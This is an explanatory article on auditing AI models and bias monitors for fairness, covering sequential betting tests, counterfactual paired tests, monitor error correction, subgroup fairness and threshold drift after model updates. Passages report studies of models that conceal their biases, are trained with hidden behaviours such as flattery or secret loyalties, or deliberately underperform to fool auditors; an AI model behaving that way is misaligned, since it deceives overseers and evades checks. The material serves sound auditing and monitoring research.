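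Betting can also produce an interval. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses it to measure a classifier's errors from labels that people check one by one. It runs two bets against every possible value of the unknown quantity and keeps each value unless one of the bets has won enough to rule it out. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid no matter when data collection stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks, so that a tester can stop asking questions once the score is precise enough.

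Chugg and colleagues tested their betting method on credit, census and health insurance data, comparing it with a standard test repeated on each new batch of decisions. Without a correction for repetition, the standard test was occasionally faster, but only with a very high false-alarm rate. With the correction, it was usually slower. The betting method also worked when an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps, but it isn't guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and later closes.

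### Tolerances and alarms

Few regulators would penalize a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. To test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, Chugg and colleagues have the gambler split her money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtract the tolerance from the difference in every pair. Detection then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the employer tolerated a gap of four points, the six-point gap would exceed the tolerance by only two points, and the audit would need at least nine times as many applicants.

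Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found the same difficulty in the experiments in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. Their audit could find compliance, find a violation or reach no conclusion. When a model's gap was near the tolerance, the audit often ran out of queries before reaching a conclusion. Audits of equal opportunity took more data than audits of demographic parity because they could use only data from people with a positive true outcome.

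They also tried auditing the models' scores instead of their decisions. This sometimes saved many queries for demographic parity, but it didn't reliably help when the gap was near the tolerance or with equal opportunity. The gap in scores can also differ from the gap in decisions. If one group scores 0.6 and the other 0.9, a classifier that accepts everyone above 0.5 has a large gap in scores and none in decisions. The employer's case is easier because the model draws its decision at random from its probabilities, so the average probability of an invitation equals the invitation rate.

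Some monitoring tools leave out the margin of error. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents software that plots fairness measures live and raises an alarm when the observed gap passes a threshold. In one demonstration, the software tracked the Google Play Store's moderation decisions during December 2025. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, but the share for German often fell below 80%. A pattern that lasts a month is unlikely to be noise, but a raw threshold is unreliable on small samples. With 100 applicants per group and a true rate of 27% in both, the observed gap would exceed five points nearly 40% of the time. Users can reduce this problem by having FairMon pull early estimates towards an expected value.

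Decisions can also change the population that the monitor is measuring. When a bank lends to people who then default, their credit scores fall, which affects their next applications. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that can track the resulting gap between groups, but only if it is given the amount by which each repayment or default shifts the group's average. An employer would rarely know how much a refusal discourages others from applying.

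### One sentence about religion

An auditor who can choose the inputs can create comparable applicants instead of waiting for them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. One language model reads 30 example inputs and suggests factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. For each factor, the system writes two versions of every input, one with the factor and one without, and the model being tested decides on both.

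Pairs with the same decision twice say nothing about the direction of an effect, so the analysis, known as McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. If b pairs flipped in favour of the factor and c against it, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c).

If the factor has no effect, b and c should be about equal.

The system starts with about 200 inputs and doubles the number at each stage. It requires much stronger evidence at the early stages. For a single factor tested at the 5% level, the p-value must be below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the inputs, 0.006 after half and 0.05 at the end. The actual thresholds are stricter because the system divides the 5% among all the factors it tests. It also drops factors that have little chance of reaching significance. Together these rules save about a third of the computation.

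Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The main effects that the models' reasoning mostly left out, shown in the table, ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

| Task | Inputs | Effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Women favoured in five models, Black candidates in five, Spanish speakers in one |
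| Loans | 2,500 | Women favoured in five models, proficient English in three, a formal tone in two, ethnic minorities in two, minority religions in one |
| University admissions | 1,500 | Women favoured in three models, racial minorities in four |

Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, and the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over the 2,500 inputs. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

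The reported p-value of about one in a million implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130, more than a third, against it. A monitor that inferred the direction of religious bias from a single flip would therefore often be wrong, but the flips taken together leave little doubt that the bias favours the minority religion.

This method needs many pairs because each decision is partly random. If the employer's model reacts to the group signal, detecting the average effect of 2.25 points on group B's applicants would take about 4,800 pairs of files.

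To test the system, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to favour or disfavour certain factors. The system found 85% of the biases they told the model to conceal, and correctly excluded all of those they told it to state openly. Because the system excludes biases that a model states openly, the absence of a finding doesn't mean equal treatment. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, had no findings in admissions largely because it often mentioned demographics in its reasoning.

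The added text can also change more than the intended factor. A language model checked for this and removed 42% of the proposed factors, but some confounded ones may have passed. The 3.7 points are an average effect on invented loan applications, so they don't measure the difference in approval rates at any bank.

### The same request under different names

OpenAI used a similar design for ordinary conversations, which usually have no yes-or-no decision to count. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently depending on their names. The study took real requests, generated responses for users with names typical of different groups, and had GPT-4o compare the responses in pairs. It covered 66 kinds of task and 1.1 million distinct prompts.

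In one example, a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving a woman the teaching projects and a man the engineering ones could reinforce a stereotype. But if the model chose between the two at random for everyone, a quarter of the pairs would show this pattern and another quarter would show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate:

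net rate = share of pairs matching a harmful stereotype − share matching its reverse.

The random chooser scores zero, although a judge who saw only one pair might reasonably object to it.

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on randomly chosen English prompts for every model tested. It was highest when users asked for a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on that task, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The final models had roughly 3 to 12 times less of this bias than the versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred responses.

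These rates depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which were poor at first. When the instructions included which response went to which group, it rated almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. Eloundou and colleagues then compared its ratings with human ratings. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.76 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.75 for Asian and white names, but only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The gender results are therefore much more trustworthy than the results for Hispanic and white names.

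OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* also lists as limits its focus on English, two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and common American names. The models it tested are now old, but OpenAI's system card for the much newer GPT-5.6 still includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

### A gap that comes from the monitor

If a monitor's accuracy varies between groups, its scores can show a difference in bias that doesn't exist. Suppose the monitor looks for a kind of bias that one response can show, such as an unjustified stereotype. In the table, the model is equally biased towards both groups.

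| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are truly biased | 5% | 5% |
| Share of biased responses caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unbiased responses flagged | 2% | 5% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all responses | 4% | 4% |
| False flags, as a share of all responses | 1.9% | 4.75% |
| All flags | 5.9% | 8.75% |

The monitor flags group B's responses almost one and a half times as often. This could easily happen with a probe that has partly learned to recognise the group. More data would make this false gap more likely to reach significance. With about 1,300 responses per group, it would be significant in an ordinary test 80% of the time. The betting test would also correctly reject the hypothesis of equal flag rates, since the rates do differ.

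Unequal error rates can also hide a real gap. If 8% of group B's responses were biased, and the monitor caught only 51% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag 5.9% of group B's responses, the same share as in group A.

The correction is simple if the error rates are known. Let q be the share of responses flagged in a group, s the share of biased responses caught and f the share of unbiased responses flagged. If π is the true share of biased responses, then q = π × s + (1 − π) × f, and therefore

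π = (q − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives (0.059 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 5% for group A and (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 5% for group B.

The correction requires s and f for each group separately. An auditor who used the average false positive rate of 3.5% for both groups would estimate that 3.1% of group A's responses and 6.9% of group B's were biased. This false gap is larger than the one without the correction.

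The auditor also needs precise estimates of the error rates. Suppose the auditor estimated group B's false positive rate from 200 responses known to be unbiased. The uncertainty in that estimate alone would put a margin of about ±4 points around the corrected 5%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 12,000 such responses. Someone has to label them, and they have to be representative of the responses the monitor scores in use, so measuring a monitor's errors is a large part of auditing it.

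### When the group label is a guess

Errors in the group label cause different problems. If the employer doesn't know applicants' groups, a probe could guess them from the activations. Suppose the probe is right for 90% of each group and its mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. The applicants it labels A are 90% from group A and 10% from group B, so their invitation rate is 29.4%, compared with 24.6% for those labelled B. The measured gap shrinks from six points to 4.8, and the audit needs about 1.6 times as many applicants.

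This kind of error is fairly harmless, because it can only make a gap look smaller. But the probe reads the same activations that produce the decision, so its mistakes may well be related to the decision. Suppose a model invites exactly 270 of 1,000 applicants in each group. The probe labels everyone in group A correctly but mistakes 100 members of group B for members of group A, because their files resemble group A's. If the model likes such files and invites 60 of those 100, the recorded figures are:

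- Labelled A: 330 invitations among 1,100 applicants, or 30%.
- Labelled B: 210 invitations among 900 applicants, or 23.3%.

A fair model now appears to have a gap of nearly seven points, although the probe labelled 95% of applicants correctly. To correct this, the auditor would need to know how often the probe mislabels invited and refused applicants in each group, which requires true labels for a sample of both.

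Experiments with invented names or inserted sentences avoid mislabelling, but they measure how the AI responds to those signals, which is not quite the same as how it responds to the group. Many members of group B, for example, will have names that no researcher would choose to represent it.

### Unfair subgroups behind a fair average

Correct labels can still be too coarse. Suppose each group consists of 500 applicants under 40 and 500 who are older, and the model invites them at these rates:

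| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| Group B | 18% | 36% | 27% |
| All | 27% | 27% | 27% |

A monitor that compared only the two groups, or only the two age ranges, would find no gap. Yet younger applicants from group B have half the chance that younger applicants from group A have. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) and proposed checking a large family of subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. Their definition weights each subgroup's departure from the overall rate by the subgroup's size, so a large gap in a tiny subgroup may be acceptable.

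Checking every subgroup quickly becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can define 59,048 subgroups by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring each attribute. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a fair model would produce about 3,000 alarms. Dividing the 5% among all the tests keeps false alarms rare, but each test then needs about four times as much data. With 2,000 applicants, the narrowest subgroups would contain about two people each. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst subgroup is computationally hard in general. In practice, they train a second classifier to search for it.

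Multicalibration, introduced by Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018, applies the same idea to scores. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large family, including subgroups that overlap. The basic algorithm finds a subgroup and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score, adjusts those scores, and repeats. The process ends because every adjustment reduces the squared error.

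If the monitor's score for bias is calibrated within a group, the average score there equals the base rate, the true share of biased responses. The employer could then add up the scores directly, without a threshold or the correction formula. With a multicalibrated monitor, the sums would also be approximately right for sufficiently large subgroups. Calibration on all responses together isn't enough, because scores that are too high for one group and too low for the other can cancel out. Calibration within every group still holds only for data like the data used to establish it. If an update halves the share of biased responses in group B and the monitor's false alarms continue as before, its scores for that group will be too high until someone labels new responses and recalibrates it.

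## How to audit a monitor that is said to detect bias

Many employers will buy a monitor instead of building one, and will have to judge someone else's claim that it detects bias. They can audit that claim in six steps. Some are established practice, and others are new proposals that follow from the fairness theorems and the sampling theory.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim | Established in outline; naming the fairness criterion and the groups is a proposal |
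| 2. Reassign the same letters between the groups | Proposal |
| 3. Test on models with a trained-in bias and on clean ones | Established in research |
| 4. Measure the monitor's errors in each group | Established |
| 5. Apply Chouldechova's identity to the flags | Proposal, based on an established theorem |
| 6. Check the threshold in use | Established in statistics, recent for activation monitors |

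### A claim that could turn out to be false

Nobody can test the claim that a monitor "detects bias with 95% accuracy", because it could refer to insults in letters, to a disposition or to a gap in invitation rates. The auditor needs a version that names the criterion, the groups, the population and the error rates. Two examples are:

- In letters to applicants for this job, the monitor flags at least 80% of those that contain an unjustified remark about the applicant's group and at most 2% of the others, both in group A and in group B.
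- After a hiring round with 1,000 applicants per group, the monitor raises an alarm at most 5% of the time if the invitation rates are equal, and at least 80% of the time if they differ by six points.

A monitor that scores one letter at a time could meet the first claim. The second also requires a record of decisions by group.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists eight things that anyone making a claim about an activation monitor should fix in advance: what the monitor predicts, what information a rival detector may use, which cases count as the same case, when the monitor takes its reading, the unit in which users count false alarms, the rival detector itself, the data used to set the threshold, and the costs. The list is for safety monitors in general, so an auditor of a bias monitor has to add the fairness criterion and the groups.

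A monitor's error rate can change a lot depending on whether it is measured per message or per applicant. Suppose a vendor correctly reports that its monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and each applicant receives ten messages. If the errors are independent, about 40% of applicants who received only harmless messages will get at least one flag (1 − 0.95^10).

An activation monitor should be compared with a detector that reads only the text, because a model computes its activations from the text it has read. As Gao points out, a detector with the same text and unlimited computing power could do at least as well. If the activation monitor beats a text classifier, the activations made the information easier to extract, but this doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. A bias monitor should also be compared with a very simple rule that uses only the applicant's group and whether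 the letter is a refusal. If that rule is as accurate as the monitor, the monitor may have learned nothing more.

### The same letters, sent to different people

The reassignment test checks whether a monitor's scores could reflect unequal invitation rates. The auditor takes the 2,000 letters from one hiring round (540 invitations and 1,460 refusals) and removes names and anything else that reveals the applicant's group. The auditor then assigns the letters to applicants in three ways.

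| | Invitations to group A | Invitations to group B | Refusals to group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 270 | 270 | 730 |
| Lower rate for group B | 300 | 240 | 760 |
| Lower rate for group A | 240 | 300 | 700 |

A monitor that reads only the response gives a letter the same score whoever receives it. Its average score, highest score and number of flags are therefore the same in all three versions, although only one version satisfies demographic parity. Since this result follows from logic alone, the auditor runs the test mainly to check whether the monitor reads only the letter. If the scores change, information about the group has reached the monitor some other way.

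The test also helps to interpret a vendor's demonstration. Suppose the vendor shows that the monitor scores letters from an unfair model higher than letters from a fair one. If the monitor reads only the letters, the two models must have worded them differently or sent different numbers of refusals. The monitor has detected one of these differences, which another unfair model might not show.

A monitor that reads activations needs a different procedure, because the model has read the application before it writes the letter. The auditor can prepare two versions of each application that differ only in the group signal, place the reassigned letter after the matching version, and run the model over the combined text without generating new text. The scores may now differ between the three assignments.

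A monitor can produce such a difference without detecting bias. One that flags every refusal to group B would raise 730 flags when the rates are equal and 760 when group B has the lower rate. But it would raise only 700 when group A has the lower rate, and it would also raise 760 for a model that invited 24% of both groups. The auditor should therefore test all four cases and require an alarm in both unequal cases and in neither of the equal ones. To pass, a monitor has to keep records across responses so that it can compare the groups.

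This version of the test checks only for demographic parity. To check for equal opportunity, the auditor would reassign letters only among strong applicants.

### Models with a trained-in bias

An auditor who tests a monitor on an ordinary model usually doesn't know how biased the model is. Researchers get around this by deliberately training a bias into a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Some versions learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, others to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others to choose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers used matching questions without the relevant patient detail to check that the model's answers depended on it.

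A language model agent then examined 163 of these versions and tried to name the bias. It succeeded most often with race, less often with gender and least often with age. Three tools that read or changed the model's activations all helped with race, but one of them, which pushes activations towards honesty, lowered the agent's average score for age by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. A good result on one kind of bias is therefore weak evidence about another.

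The training method also affected the results. Training on the biased answers alone damaged the models' medical knowledge more than training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Among the versions biased by race, the tools uncovered more about the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among the versions biased by gender, the tools uncovered less in those that had kept more general conversational ability. These are correlations, but they suggest that an auditor should use several training methods and check that the altered models still work normally.

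Access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee better detection. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a larger set of altered models, 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery and secret political loyalties. An agent that could only chat with a model included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No tool that used activations did as well. Discovering an unknown behaviour is harder than checking for a specified bias, so these success rates don't apply directly to a bias monitor.

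Clean models are just as necessary, since a monitor that flagged every model would catch every planted bias. In a trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors examined three clean models along with two that researchers had trained to underperform on purpose, so the auditors could also make false accusations. Three clean models are too few to estimate an error rate, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 63% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm. Repeated hiring rounds from one clean model would reveal alarms due to chance, but not alarms caused by harmless features that only some models have.

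A useful test set for the employer would include models with gaps of 3, 6 and 12 points against each group, clean models, and models that are harsher towards everyone. The clean models should receive the same amount of training as the biased ones, but on neutral material, because narrow training can leave traces in the activations that a monitor might detect instead of the bias. The small gaps matter most. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model gave the age-biased answer to about three-quarters of the relevant questions. A monitor could pass a test on that model and still miss the employer's six-point gap.

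Auditors can also plant a disparity directly in the data to test what their analysis can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of patients for medical triage. Their analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the estimate for the smaller one was too imprecise to exclude zero. They consider the method reliable only for planted disparities of 0.25 or more.

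### False alarms in each group

Correcting for a monitor's mistakes requires its miss rate and its false positive rate in each group, so the auditor has to measure both. Telling a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, takes

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/0.01² ≈ 2,300

unbiased responses per group. Misses cost even more to measure when biased responses are rare. Telling a detection rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 biased responses per group, and if 5% of responses are biased, someone has to label about 5,800 per group to find that many.

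The test items should also match between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test for hate speech detectors, with the names of seven groups in turn. They compared a detector's errors on sentences about one group with its average errors on the same sentences about the other six. All four language models they tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones) above 95%. But one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often.

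The models' explanations suggest why. A model might describe a contemptuous sentence as an attack on a group when it is about trans people, but as personal dislike when the same sentence is about women. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. The definition didn't list immigration status, and one model missed more hateful statements about immigrants after it was added. A vendor can't reliably fix unequal errors just by writing a better definition into the monitor's instructions.

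Matching also removed some apparent unfairness. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors about Black people involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On matched templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points, with an error range that extended almost to zero. The test had only 96 harmless templates per group, enough to detect large differences but far too few to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

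Vohra and Ravikiran made a similar mistake in one of their own checks and corrected it. Rewording a request seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points compared with white candidates. But the two groups had been paired with different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 points when the comparison used the same applications.

Detectors trained to find bias tend to have more even error rates across types of bias than general models that only receive instructions. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined twelve datasets into 46,781 texts, most of them biased on one or more of nine grounds, such as gender, religion or age. The miss rates for the easiest and hardest grounds differed by about 60 percentage points for two small models working from instructions alone, and by about 20 for the best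 trained detectors. Even the trained detectors had trouble with texts that attacked people on two grounds at once. One detector's miss rate for texts about both gender and sexual orientation differed by 44 points from its rate for texts about one of them alone.

Their results also show that a general safety filter can be a poor bias monitor. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens chatbot conversations, missed 44% of the biased texts when it was given no examples. It was fairly good at recognising hate speech, but in one dataset about gender and occupations it caught none of the biased sentences, even when given ten examples.

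Sometimes unequal false alarms are unavoidable. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) derives a lower limit for detectors of AI-written essays, and the same inequality holds for any detector:

false positive rate in a group ≥ share of target cases caught − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the group's ordinary texts and the texts the detector is looking for. Suppose group B often asks a chatbot about discrimination, so that harmless answers to its members quote many insults. If the distance between those harmless answers and truly biased ones is 0.7, a monitor that catches 80% of biased answers must wrongly flag at least 10% of the harmless ones. A better probe reading the same text can't get below this limit, although a monitor with more context might.

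The auditor should measure all of this at the threshold the monitor will use. A stricter threshold lowers the total number of false alarms but can concentrate the rest in one group. In an example from *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), the group most exposed to chance alerts made up 2% of the population. It received 5% of the false alerts at a threshold of 5 and 17% at a threshold of 8.

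### When biased responses are commoner for one group

If biased responses are more common for one group than the other, a vendor cannot truthfully promise that an imperfect monitor will perform equally for both groups on all three of these measures: the share of biased responses it catches, the share of unbiased responses it wrongly flags, and the share of its flags that are correct. This follows from Chouldechova's identity, applied to flags instead of defendants.

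Suppose 5% of responses to group A and 10% of responses to group B contain an unjustified stereotype. Suppose also that the monitor catches 80% of the stereotyped responses in each group and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The table gives the results for 10,000 responses per group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased responses | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 800 |
| False flags | 190 | 180 |
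| Share of flags that are correct | 68% | 82% |

A reviewer who checks the flags will find almost a third wrong for group A and fewer than a fifth wrong for group B. The vendor could make 80% of the flags correct in both groups while still catching 80% of biased responses, but the monitor would then wrongly flag 1.05% of unbiased responses in group A and 2.2% in group B. An auditor would need about 1,800 unbiased responses per group to detect that difference.

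A vendor may honestly report perfect equality between groups, because test sets often contain as many biased examples as unbiased ones, which gives both groups an artificial base rate of 50%. On such a set, about 98% of this monitor's flags would be correct in each group. The conflict appears only when the monitor reads real responses. The auditor should therefore ask for the base rates behind any reported precision and recalculate the precision for the population named in the claim. The auditor can also use the identity to check the vendor's arithmetic quickly, because four figures that don't satisfy it can't all describe the same group.

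The right measure of equality depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag delays the applicant's letter, equal false positive rates mean that harmless letters are delayed equally often in both groups. If a recruiter uses flags to decide which letters to rewrite, it may matter more that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The claim should specify the measure before the audit starts, because otherwise the vendor can choose whichever one makes the monitor look better.

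### A good ranking and a bad alarm

Gao tested monitors on four tasks, none of which concerned bias, to see how useful a monitor with a high AUC is in practice. Each threshold had to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, with 95% confidence. The first two monitors in the table combined activations with information from the text, and the other two used only activations.

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Cases caught at the 5% threshold |
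|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% |
| The model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% |
| An agent will obey a malicious instruction planted in its data | 0.922 | 0 of 38 |
| A web-browsing agent will fail its task safely or not | 0.874 | No threshold possible |

A threshold with this guarantee needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. Gao had only 23 for the web-browsing agent, where the monitor had to predict whether a task would fail. With 59 cases, the auditor can set the threshold at the highest score among them. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the 59 did would be less than 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% requires 299 cases. Several letters to the same applicant count as one case, and a guarantee for each group requires the full number of cases from each group.

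Even a carefully chosen threshold can produce more false alarms than intended on new cases. In the test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20%, which Gao attributes to a difference between the cases used to set the thresholds and the new ones. False alarms can also be concentrated in one type of case. A text-based monitor in the same test wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved Slack, a workplace messaging program. A monitor could likewise wrongly flag cases from one applicant group more often than others.

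Choosing the monitor with the highest AUC doesn't solve this. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%.

### Model updates and rounding errors

An audit applies to one version of the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the same probe and threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 such comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

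In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. In another case, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged but still pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold. Nine of the ten large increases came from updates to a base model, usually ones in which the developer trained it to follow instructions. Such training changes a model more than most updates to a finished product do, but two of the eight updates that did not start from a base model also changed the rate by a factor of two or more.

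*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* measured changes in AUC across 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training run. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. A correction that maps the new activations back onto the old ones, without new labels, repaired all 111 damaged cases in a follow-up test, but repair was judged by AUC. When Shire and Kim tried such corrections, the AUC held up, but one of their two methods left every false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5.

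Choosing a new threshold worked better. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model, and the new thresholds brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases they report. This is harder for a monitor that reads responses, because the stored responses come from the old model and the new one may write differently. A bias monitor's false positive rate also needs to be checked in each group. If an update raised the scores of harmless responses to group B more than those to group A, a single new threshold could restore the overall rate but leave the two groups with different rates.

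How the computer runs the model can also change a verdict, because rounding errors depend on the number format and on how many requests it processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models and compared their verdicts on the same texts under different settings. When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. This rose to 2.8% by the twentieth word or word piece of the response, although overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 points.

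Most of those changes happened because tiny rounding differences had led the model to write different words. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the words differed and about 0.15% of cases where they matched. The tasks were sentiment and spam detection, and verdicts changed about equally often in both directions, so the effect on a group's flag rate would probably be small. It matters more for individuals, because at a rate of 2.8%, about 55 of the employer's 2,000 letters would get a different verdict under different settings. An auditor can measure this by running the same applications twice and reporting how many verdicts change in each group.

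### Claims that an audit can support

An auditor should report differences in a model's activations separately from differences in its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but internal signals that influenced hiring did. A monitor could correctly detect those signals, but its owner would be wrong to report them as a gap in hiring.

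The table assumes an imperfect monitor and an audit of one model version, in one defined use.

| Claim | Can an audit support it? | Reason, or data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches at least 80% of letters with an unjustified remark about the applicant's group | Yes | Enough labelled letters from each group |
| The monitor flags at most 2% of unbiased letters in each group | Yes | Labelled unbiased letters, scored at the threshold in use |
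| The monitor ranks biased letters above unbiased ones | Yes | Labelled letters; the result doesn't cover any particular threshold |
| Responses to group B are biased more often | Only with added data | The monitor's error rates in each group |
| The model invites group B less often | Only with added data | Decisions counted by group, about 860 applicants per group for a gap of six points |
| Qualified applicants have equal chances in both groups | Only with added data | Whether refused applicants could have done the job |
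| The group signal lowered this applicant's chance | Only with added data | Runs of the same file with the signal changed |
| The monitor still works after an update | Only with added data | New labelled responses from the updated model |
| This refusal shows that the model invites group B less often | No | The same letter could come from a model with equal rates |
| The monitor raised no flags, so the groups have equal invitation rates | No | Reassigning the letters changes the rates but not the scores |
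| The activations differ by group, so the model discriminates | No | A model can encode a group without using it |
| Error rates and precision are equal in both groups, although biased responses are commoner in one | No | Chouldechova's identity rules it out |
| The model is free of bias | No | The claim names no criterion, groups or population |
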